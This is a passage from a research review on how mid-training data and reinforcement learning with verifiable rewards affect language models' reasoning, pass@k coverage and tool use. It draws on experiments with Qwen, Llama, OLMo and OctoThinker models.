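Without mixed examples, neither Qwen model improved at all, despite having mastered both operations. Gemma did improve, but before reinforcement learning it had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. As few as one in about 21,000 responses may have been correct, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that their model learned to chain problems together through reward only if its fine-tuning examples included some short chains.

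These results fit the idea that the threshold for calling a behaviour "absent" depends on how many responses are sampled. They also show that testing the component skills separately can be misleading. A model might write good Python and reason well about numbers, yet almost never combine the two in a complete solution. Rewarding correct answers would then have few such solutions to reinforce, and a few hundred examples could make a large difference.

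### When does reward raise pass@k?

Zhang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to test whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do or only makes it more reliable. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. They then tried reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty.

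On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the model could already solve nearly all of them in 128 attempts. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently worked. Those problems were hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough for the model to earn some reward. When the training problems were much easier or harder, the reward soon stopped increasing.

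The model improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations after practising on shorter ones. It had learned to carry a familiar procedure further than its pretraining examples did. However, it may already have been able to solve these longer problems before practising, but too rarely for a correct solution to appear in 128 attempts.

This helps explain the fall in pass@64 Zhao and colleagues saw on GSM8K. Their pretraining data contained millions of solved problems in the style of that test, so the model had less room to improve. On the far harder AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, the pass@64 of their 1B model pretrained on all three sets rose from 25.1% to 38.2% after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Some of the AIME problems may overlap with the MATH problems behind its pretraining data, but the model also improved on the 2022–2024 exams.

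Bansal and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that pass@32 on GSM8K rose when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, but fell slightly when they first fine-tuned the model on solutions to the same questions. Zhao and colleagues did no separate fine-tuning, but the solved problems in their pretraining mixture may have had a similar effect.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, direct reinforcement learning on a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Some runs from such early checkpoints failed, and the reported gains come from the successful ones.

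#### Dividing a budget between mid-training and reward

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of splitting a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for most of both stages. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length, while the reverse split was best on problems with 15 to 20 operations. This pattern held for budgets from about 1 billion to 20 billion tokens' worth of computation.

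Reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems once the budget reached 8.4 billion tokens. Mid-training was therefore most useful for making the model reliable on problems like those it had practised, and less useful for solving the hardest ones, at least when there was enough computation for a long search.

### From small models to real tools

The best-supported lesson for tool use is that earlier training data can determine which behaviours reward can strengthen. The specific numbers are much less likely to apply to larger models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1% of the data was roughly 100 million tokens. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so even 0.1% would be 5.9 billion, more than half of Zhang and colleagues' entire corpus. A large model can therefore be trained on many examples of something that makes up a tiny share of its data.

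Size is another limitation, since the largest model trained from scratch in these studies had 4 billion parameters, fewer than the larger ToRL and ZeroTIR models. Zhao and colleagues found that the preferred format changed between 150M and 1B parameters, so we can't assume the 1B model's preference for prose would persist at 7B.

A working tool also changes what the model can learn. In Echo Chamber, a program with an error received no reward, whereas ToRL's model could try to repair it. Success with code could therefore rise in ways that aren't possible when only the grader runs the program. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could call a tool and use the result.

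A useful next experiment would be to repeat *Echo Chamber* with a live interpreter. Researchers could pretrain several models on mixtures that differ only in how many programs they contain and how many of those programs are followed by their output. They could then connect each model to an interpreter and count the programs it writes from the first step of reinforcement learning. This would show whether notebooks and similar documents are enough to prepare a model for ToRL's set-up.

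Work on larger models with real tools has not yet filled this gap. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares a mid-trained coding model with one that skipped mid-training, after giving both the same supervised fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the mid-trained model led 63.2% to 61.2%. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, it still led, 63.0% to 60.4%. A single short run can't show whether mid-training changes how much a model gains from reinforcement learning.

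## Can mid-training prepare a model that reward alone does not improve?

Mid-training can make a model improve under a reward that did little for it before, at least in mathematics and short programming problems without tools. Wang and colleagues mid-trained a Llama model, and after reinforcement learning it matched a Qwen model of the same size. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao and colleagues found that rewarding correct programs rarely helped a model during pretraining but helped in every run once mid-training had begun.

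Establishing what mid-training supplies is harder. It may add knowledge, such as how to solve a kind of problem, or a habit of answering in a certain form, such as working through the steps, giving one answer and stopping. Or it may make reinforcement learning more stable, so that the model keeps its gains as training continues. The difference matters for tool use because a model that can't program needs different data from one that knows Python but seldom writes programs where an interpreter would run them.

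### Llama and Qwen under the same reward

Wang and colleagues first applied the same GRPO training to the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on a set of math problems called MATH8K. The prompt contained only the problem and the labels "Question" and "Answer".

Qwen's scores rose on both easy and hard tests, and its correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama gained little, and its GSM8K score fell. It typically began its responses with an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. These responses skipped the reasoning that should come before the answer, so the reward probably had few reasoned solutions to strengthen.

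### What 20 billion tokens changed

The researchers then mid-trained the Llama model on different data mixtures, with 20 billion tokens for each, and repeated the reinforcement learning. In the table, "short" and "long" describe worked solutions, and the long ones include self-checking and backtracking.

| Mid-training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages from FineMath-4plus | Marginal gain, with responses growing to the limit |
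| Mathematical web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro or its larger version, Pro-Max | Large gain |
| MegaMath pages and 10% short solutions | No better than the pages alone |
| MegaMath pages and 10% long solutions | Much better, but with sudden drops in score |
| MegaMath pages, 10% short solutions and 1% instruction data | Better than without instruction data after 200 steps, with steadier lengths |
| MegaMath pages, 10% long solutions and 1% instruction data | Better than without instruction data after 150 steps, but scores still fell in the end |

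These models' scores differed much less before reinforcement learning. Training on the MegaMath pages gave slightly higher scores than training on FineMath, and adding the solutions raised them only a little more.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the web collections to quality, but the collections also differ in size. The model went through FineMath-4plus's 9.6 billion tokens about twice but saw only about a quarter of Pro-Max's 74 billion. The researchers also had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct clean up and rewrite the pages in Pro-Max. Such pages may teach a model both mathematics and how to set it out in an orderly way.

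The drops in score with long solutions could be fixed without new data. A more detailed prompt describing an assistant that thinks before it answers made response lengths grow more smoothly, but scores still fell late in training. Scores improved throughout training when the researchers kept this prompt and also limited responses to 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. The model had therefore learned enough from mid-training to improve, and the earlier runs had failed because the training was unstable.

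In a longer mid-training run on Pro-Max, the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it. Ordinary tests of a base model evidently don't measure everything that prepares it for reinforcement learning.

### The full recipe

Wang and colleagues used these findings to train the OctoThinker family of models in two stages. The first stage used 200 billion tokens and a constant learning rate. Rewritten mathematical pages made up 72.5% of the mixture, general web pages 10%, worked solutions 5%, and code or text containing code the remaining 12.5%.

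The second stage used 20 billion tokens and a falling learning rate. It had three versions, with long solutions, short solutions or both. Questions with solutions made up 30% of each mixture, because larger shares had added little benefit in smaller trials. In those trials, solutions to problems like those in GSM8K and MATH had also helped more than question-and-answer text from the web.

These are the scores of the 3B models before reinforcement learning, measured with worked examples in the prompt:

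| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% |
| After the first stage | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| After the second stage, long solutions | 56.1% | 25.8% |
| After the second stage, both kinds | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| After the second stage, short solutions | 63.3% | 31.4% |

The version with long solutions had the lowest scores of the three before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two finished slightly behind. At 1B, however, the version with long solutions did slightly worse than the others.

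So Llama's earlier failure did not come from something fixed about the model family, such as its architecture. But the remedy used over twice as many tokens as Olmo 3's mid-training, and many of the long solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models. The OctoThinker model had therefore already imitated the kind of reasoning that reinforcement learning then rewarded.

None of these models had access to a tool. The first stage included about 25 billion tokens of code and text containing code, which might have encouraged code reasoning, but Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy and response length rather than code reasoning. They list a version for tool-integrated reasoning as future work.

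### Following one model through its training

Mao and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to 25 pretraining checkpoints and 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, all with the same architecture and number of parameters. They did no mid-training themselves and used checkpoints that the model's developers had released from throughout its training.

They wanted to measure *reachability*, which is how far and how readily a model can improve from its current state under stated limits. For a checkpoint θ, a training budget B and a set of allowed training procedures, they define it as

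Reach(θ, B) = the highest expected score that any allowed procedure can produce from θ within B

The expectation is over the randomness of training. Subtracting the checkpoint's current score gives the reachable gain. Nobody can try every procedure, but the expected gain from any one of them is a lower bound on the reachable gain.

Training with random rewards gives a lower bound on what a model can reach without any information about which answers are right. The researchers prove that replacing the answer checker would not change a random-reward run, because the training never uses the checker.

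For the main task, they generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. Each run had 500 steps, with one question and four responses per step, for a total of 2,000 responses. This is slightly fewer than ToRL's model produced in a single step. They did four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards for each checkpoint.

| OLMo-2-7B checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
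|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | 78.9 | −6.7 |

Mao and colleagues call the first three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). As in OctoThinker, a checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning poorly predicted its score afterward. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55.0%, respectively. Correct rewards also worked very well on the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, so this task didn't require mid-training.

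#### Random rewards remained a gamble

Four of the eight runs account for the 26.8-point average gain. They ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Random rewards produced an average gain of more than 10 points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, and at one they lowered performance by 11.8 points.

Mid-training still made large gains possible. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints. But 35 of the 96 reached 50% at some point, and 20 of those ended below it.

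A smaller experiment showed the same fragility. The researchers gave correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Two of the five runs climbed to 78.5% and 90.5%, then fell to 1.0% and 3.0%.

#### Identical responses, different learners

A mid-trained model might improve more just because it writes better responses to learn from. To test this, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and had each write a set of responses. They stored the responses with random rewards and trained both checkpoints on each set, running each combination 16 times.

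| Source of the responses | Model trained on them | Average score before and after | Highest final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% → 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% → 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 27.2% | 57.0% |

The mid-trained model gained more on average from both sets. Chen and colleagues attribute some models' gains from random rewards to reward misalignment. That effect depends on how many responses are correct, so it can't explain a difference between two models trained on the same responses. Some of these runs also made large gains without clipping, as did a few of Shao and colleagues' runs.

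The statistical support is weaker than it appears from the table. Of six tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, the mid-trained model's score changed more, up or down, when both models trained on the pretrained model's responses. None of the tests for larger gains remained significant.

#### Random tokens in place of questions

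Mao and colleagues next asked what the model needed from its prompt. They took the checkpoint at 50 billion tokens of mid-training and replaced every training question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and mark the answer. They still tested the model on real questions.

With this instruction, four of 32 random-reward runs gained more than 10 points, and one rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction also made score drops more likely. Half the runs that kept it changed by more than 10 points in either direction, and their average score fell to 17.5%.

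Qwen2.5-7B responded similarly. Four of its eight runs with the instruction gained more than 10 points, and the best rose from about 44% to 91.5%. No run without the instruction changed by more than 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B had one large gain and three collapses with the instruction, and some losses without it.

These models can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so the instruction seems to have drawn out a way of answering they already had, which chance updates then strengthened or damaged. The comparison is flawed because the fully random prompts also excluded digits and words such as "math" and "answer", but the instruction is the more obvious difference.

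#### Writing programs

In the closest of these experiments to tool use, the model wrote short Python functions to solve problems from a set called MBPP. Each prompt included one test that the function had to pass. The checker ran each function against all the tests, but the model never saw the results, so it was not using a tool.

Reinforcement learning with correct rewards, run once from each of eight pretraining checkpoints, left accuracy at 0.5% or lower from seven of them and raised it to 11.0% from the other. From the four mid-training checkpoints, all 16 runs with correct rewards ended between 16.5% and 27.0%. Before those runs, the model's most likely answers solved none of the test problems at three of the four checkpoints. Random rewards were far less dependable. Their best result was 19.0%, and only five of 32 runs from the mid-training checkpoints ended above 5%.

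Another task needed no mid-training. The model had to combine invented facts in the prompt, such as who someone's teacher was and where that teacher lived. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised its score from 3.0% to about 97%. The point at which reward becomes useful therefore depends on the task, and a model that succeeds at reasoning over facts in a prompt may not be ready to learn programming from reward.

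#### OLMo-3 and SmolLM2

OLMo-3-7B followed a similar order on the arithmetic problems, but random rewards became effective later. Starting from the end of pretraining, training with correct rewards raised its accuracy from 15.5% to over 90%, while no random-reward run ended above 15%. After 4.2 billion tokens of mid-training, one of eight random-reward runs gained more than 10 points. After 100 billion, four did, and the best reached 90%.

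Random rewards did not improve Olmo 3 Base in Ettinger and colleagues' control, perhaps because their prompts already suited the model. Mao and colleagues used new problems, so their gains are unlikely to come from memorized test answers.

SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, reached only the receptive stage. Correct rewards raised its last checkpoint from 3.0% to 54% in one run and 78% in another, while all eight random-reward runs ended at 7.5% or lower. Only four checkpoints of each model were tested this way, so the timing is approximate.

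### Knowledge, form or stability?

OLMo-2's mid-training included problems in the style of GSM8K, among them GSM8K's own training questions, and used a different learning-rate schedule. The arithmetic test problems were also in that style. The checkpoint scores alone therefore don't distinguish the effects of new knowledge, practice with a form of answer, and a change in how the model responds to updates.

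#### The scoring rule hid some ability

A check on the scoring gives the best evidence about form. Some untrained checkpoints answered the question, then made up another and answered it too. The usual scoring rule could take its number from the second answer, so Mao and colleagues rescored the two checkpoints from the identical-responses experiment, ignoring everything after the next "Question:" label.

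The pretrained model's score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, overtaking the mid-trained model's, which rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. The pretrained model could apparently already solve two in five of these problems but needed to learn when to stop. Training with correct rewards had raised its average score to 82.0% under the usual rule, so perhaps half of that 79.5-point gain came from presenting its answers better.

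The new rule also changes how to interpret the random-reward results. The mid-trained model rose from 14.5% to an average of 38.4% or 39.3%, depending on which responses it trained on. The pretrained model fell from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%. The mid-trained model still responded better to training, but on average it only approached the pretrained model's starting score. Mao and colleagues have not validated this rule as a measure of ability, and it could have its own errors.

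Random rewards did not teach the requested format either. A stricter rule accepted only answers on a separate line with the required marker. All 15 successful random-reward runs fell below 50% under this rule, and 11 scored zero. For example, one model trained on random rewards correctly solved a problem about change from a purchase in two plain sentences but left out the marker.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, both in full and with the numbers removed, which left the wording and order of steps. Full solutions became useful earlier in OLMo-2's training, while those without numbers worked best later. This suggests that the later checkpoints could already do much of the arithmetic and benefited from seeing how to write out the steps. The comparison is only qualitative, because the researchers recovered the scores from an old figure and no longer had results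 for individual runs.

#### Practice on a model's own solutions

Another way to separate form from knowledge is to train a model on solutions it wrote itself, which contain little that it didn't already know. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve GSM8K problems using various strategies from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards. They kept solutions that reached the right answer and followed the intended strategy, fine-tuned the model on up to 64 per question, and then applied GRPO. They call the fine-tuning mid-training, although the model had already been through post-training and the data covered only about 7,000 questions.

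Averaged over six mathematics tests, the original model's pass@64 was 46.3%. GRPO alone lowered it to 44.2%. When the model was first fine-tuned on 16 solutions per question, its pass@64 after GRPO was 48.1%. The number of solutions per question mattered more than the number of questions. Fine-tuning on 463 questions with 16 solutions each worked better than on 7,408 questions with one each.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with solutions that followed the strategies but reached wrong answers. After GRPO, these models did worse on all six tests than models trained with GRPO alone. So showing a model varied strategies isn't enough if the examples carry them out badly. The same may apply to tools, since training on transcripts full of faulty programs could make tool calls more common but less useful.

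The model also combined the strategies in ways that none of the examples had deliberately demonstrated. Another language model classified 23.3% of the responses as using more than one strategy after fine-tuning on 16 solutions per question, and 56.7% after GRPO.

#### Rewarding partial progress

In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning itself as the preparatory stage. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and chose problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. If they had rewarded only correct answers, the model would have had almost nothing to learn from on these problems. Instead, a copy of the model compared each attempt with a human-written solution and scored the attempt's progress from 1 to 5. The model being trained never saw the solution.

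In one version, the score applied to the whole response. In the other, the judge scored the response after each section, and the reward for each section after the first was the change in score from the previous section. A section that made progress therefore received a positive signal even if the final answer was wrong. After 230 steps, the researchers switched to ordinary rewards for correct answers.

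These are the results on AIME 2026 for different kinds of preparation. The original model scored about 51%.

| Preparation | After preparation | After further training with correct-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the human solutions | 5.7% | 30.3% |
| Correct-answer rewards | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Progress rewards, whole response | 57.5% | 61.7% |
| Progress rewards, section by section | 57.5% | 63.4% |

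The supervised model had the most direct access to the solutions and did by far the worst. Xiang and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate text it would hardly ever write can disrupt its existing ability to reason. Data can therefore contain the right knowledge and still leave a model worse prepared, if its form differs too much from the model's own writing.

Progress rewards were less useful for programming. In a separate experiment, they raised Qwen3-8B's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 36.5% to 41.9%, while rewards from running the programs raised it to 55.0%. Comparing a program with one reference solution is a poor substitute for running it, because incomplete programs often don't run and correct programs can look very different from the reference.

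Both of these methods started from instruction-tuned models. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) propose using reinforcement learning during mid-training itself. They add reasoning traces to pretraining text, train the model to produce such traces, and then use a judge to reward the useful ones.

### Preparing a model to use tools

Mid-training on transcripts of tool use could teach a model the format of a call, when to make one, and how to continue from the result. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reported a small lead in fixing bugs, but that result doesn't show whether mid-training changed how the model used its tools. Several other 2026 studies did count tool calls, but they compared finished models, cold starts or earlier stages of reinforcement learning.

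Two studies compared successive generations of Alibaba's vision models. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL a tool for enlarging part of an image. Qwen3-VL was already familiar with this kind of tool, and its tool use developed in much the same way under three kinds of training. Qwen2.5-VL was less familiar with it, and its tool use depended much more on the training. Reinforcement learning without the tool nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-VL's tool calls, while a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made the calls much more common.

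*ParaVT* (2026) found a sharper contrast on questions about videos. Over 520 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL made no tool calls, while 14.4% of Qwen3-VL's responses contained one. But Qwen3-VL was initially much worse at following the required format, scoring 0.13 against about 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL. A model that tends to use tools can still be badly prepared for a particular set-up. Alibaba changed much more than the tool data between these generations, so neither comparison isolates the effect of mid-training.

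Cold starts give more control over the data. *PRIOR* (2026) describes three versions of a model, each fine-tuned on transcripts with a different number of tool calls and then given identical reinforcement learning. They reached similar accuracy but used tools very differently. The versions that began by making more calls per tool-using response still did so after reinforcement learning. But more calls in the transcripts did not make a model more likely to keep using the tool. The version trained on the fewest calls ended up using it in about 75% of its responses.

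Reinforcement learning can also strengthen tool use that is still weak after cold-start fine-tuning. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model fine-tuned on tool use averaged less than one working tool call per response on Countdown, a number puzzle. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about one, and accuracy rose as well.

Finally, a preparatory stage can reward tool use directly. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained to answer questions about images. A model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question. Another model was rewarded for tool use in a first stage but not in a second. It still made about three to five calls per question long after the first stage ended.

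## What does reward add beyond the base model's habits?

Reward makes useful tool habits more frequent and often more reliable. There is much less evidence that it creates strategies the untrained model could not have carried out with the same tool. The most striking results come from comparing a trained model that has a tool with an untrained model that doesn't, but a working tool makes a large difference even without training.

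### Two positions and a test

On one view, reward only makes existing behaviour more frequent, because it can strengthen only responses that the model already samples. Unlike training on another model's transcripts, reward can't introduce reasoning that the model would hardly ever produce.

On the other view, a working tool changes which behaviors reward can strengthen. An interpreter returns text that the model didn't write and perhaps couldn't have predicted, and training can then reward how the model responds to it. Over many steps, the model could learn long sequences of calls that it would never have completed before, even if each call was familiar.

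Pass@k makes the dispute testable. If one attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If reward only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the base model should catch up as k grows. If reward adds solutions, the trained model should keep its lead.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using Qwen2.5 and Llama models without tools. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva questions, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions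 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A high pass@k could come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model could solve, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution.

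The same test can also detect new abilities. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored clearly higher than the base model at every k.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this implies. Training typically samples eight responses per question. If one is right, the model's chance of answering correctly on each try is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that question can't raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's range of answers. An overall decline could therefore hide questions the model has newly learned to solve.

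Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the questions the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve a larger number of questions that the base model had solved. The researchers then trained the model only on questions where all eight responses were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. GRPO would have learned nothing from those questions, because subtracting the group's mean from identical rewards leaves zero. This training gave every wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, so it could still push the model away from its usual mistakes.

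The gain in coverage is small, though. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three questions, and raised it by at most 0.4 points on three other tests. Even this gain need not involve a new skill, because moving probability away from common mistakes leaves more for alternatives the model already had.

Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the effect of reward depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments fit this, because reward raised pass@128 only on problems harder than those in pretraining.

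### Rare is not the same as absent

A base model can fail a question in all of 256 attempts and still have some chance of using the right strategy. The table shows how often a strategy would appear at different starting probabilities, assuming that it always gives the right answer and is equally likely on every question. The last column is based on the 205,000 responses in a 100-step run the size of ToRL's.

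| Probability per response | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 | Expected appearances in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 2,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 64% | 205 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 9.7% | About 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

A strategy that appears once in 10,000 responses would almost never appear in a test of 256 attempts at one question, but training would still have about 20 chances to reinforce it. A score of zero for the base model is therefore weak evidence that reward created the strategy.

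Pass@k can also mislead in the other direction, because it counts right answers regardless of strategy. A base model may eventually use prose to solve a question that the trained model solves with a program.

Reward can matter a great deal even when it only makes rare behavior more common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole chain in about one attempt in 1,250. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds in more than one attempt in three. Whether this looks like amplification or a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed, because the base model would probably succeed at least once in several thousand attempts but almost never in ten.

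### The same search tool before and after training

Yue and colleagues suggested that reward might add more to what the base model can do if the model interacts with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding correct answers. Before and after training, they gave the model the same search tool and counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind it solved at least once in 64 attempts.

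| Test questions | Before | After | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last kind, the untrained model was slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of the pattern without tools, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward expanded what the model could do.

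The numbers are too small to settle it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten to two, and a split that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time under the same assumption. But 64 failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a question, because a model that solves it once in 100 attempts on average will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time.

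Their explanation is also closer to the first position than their conclusion suggests. They think training shifted the model towards the more successful of its existing strategies. Both versions stopped benefiting after about two searches, and the untrained model could predict the trained model's queries fairly well. Supervised training on example searches for the same questions reduced the last row's 77 to 73. It also cut the number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to 15, while GRPO did not reduce this variety.

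There is clearer evidence that reward can attach an old behaviour to a new trigger. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used GRPO to train agents that had a search engine and a Python interpreter, and put cues associated with searching into the training examples. The agents then searched needlessly on mathematics problems that contained such cues, and their search rate rose by up to 39.2 points. An extra reward for using tools only when necessary removed the effect.

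### Can code do what text can't?

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a theoretical argument for the second position. They begin with an earlier theorem that RLVR can't produce a response that the base model gives zero probability. Language models give every string some probability, so Lin and Xu set a threshold ε and ask which responses are at least that likely.

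Suppose that solving a problem requires the output of a function that returns m unpredictable bits, like an idealised version of the functions used in cryptography. A model with an interpreter can run the function. The same model without one has to guess the output. If the first produces a particular correct solution with probability P, the second produces it with probability

P × 2^(−m)

Just 20 bits make the solution about a million times rarer, so for some threshold it is available with the tool but not without it.

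The proof assumes that the only way to get the function's output is to run it, and that the model already writes the right call with a useful probability P. It doesn't involve reward, so a model that hasn't been trained with reward gets the same advantage from an interpreter, although reward might still be needed to raise P.

Their second argument concerns length. A few lines of Python can check ten million numbers, while checking them in prose takes at least one token per number and soon exceeds any practical limit. The argument assumes that prose has to follow the same procedure as the code. A program can add up the whole numbers to ten million in a loop, but one line of algebra gives the same total. So although some strategies are impractical in prose, prose may still be able to answer the same questions by a shorter method.

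#### Whose gain is it?

Lin and Xu tested the theory with Qwen3-8B, which isn't a base model because Alibaba had already post-trained it. They trained it with an interpreter on 10,000 problems. The third test below has 512 very hard competition problems.

| Test | Pass@1, untrained, no tool | Pass@1, trained, with tool | Pass@256, untrained, no tool | Pass@256, trained, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
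| AIME24 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME25 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The untrained model never catches up with the model that has the tool. At k = 256 the AIME differences are only two and three questions, but the gap on Omni-MATH-512 is substantial. Of the problems in that benchmark, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the tool and 1.8% only by the untrained model.

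The gain can only be attributed to the tool and the reward together, because the comparison changes both. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version, but they compared its accuracy during training and left it out of the pass@k test. They also report no pass@k for the untrained model with an interpreter. Text-only training usually loses its lead over the base model at large k, so the tool probably accounts for most of the difference at 256 attempts, but confirming this would require the missing comparisons.

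The same problem affects their finding that the tool helps with abstract problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited computation, and their model led by about 9 points at k = 256 even on the problems it rated least suitable. Training could have produced that lead even if code didn't help.

In another experiment, adjusting the training to favour early use of code moved the first program from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and raised the number of programs per problem from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME25 didn't change. Training can evidently greatly change a model's tool habits without making it better at the task.

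### Taking away execution

A tool could help by running code, by giving the model a chance to revise, or by getting the model to think in code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) separated these possibilities with a puzzle in which a model reconstructs a hidden logical formula one term at a time.

At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of new data. It has to calculate the known terms' effect on each row, cancel it, and pick the next term from 220 possibilities. A random guess is right 0.45% of the time. Later steps use the same method but need more calculation.

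With 127 known terms, the frontier models Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 each solved 3 of 100 puzzles without tools. When they could run code, Opus 4.8 solved 49 of 50 and Sol 5.6 solved all 50. Two much smaller Qwen3 reasoning models also did well with code, though the 4B model often had to run and revise its program several times.

For the control, the researchers took steps that the Qwen3 models had solved with the tool at 31 known terms. They kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output, but told the model it could no longer run anything. The model then had to find the next term from new data, with up to three revisions. Over 500 trials, the 30B model was right 0.4% of the time on every attempt and the 4B model fell from 0.2% to zero, so having a good program and chances to revise did not help here without execution.

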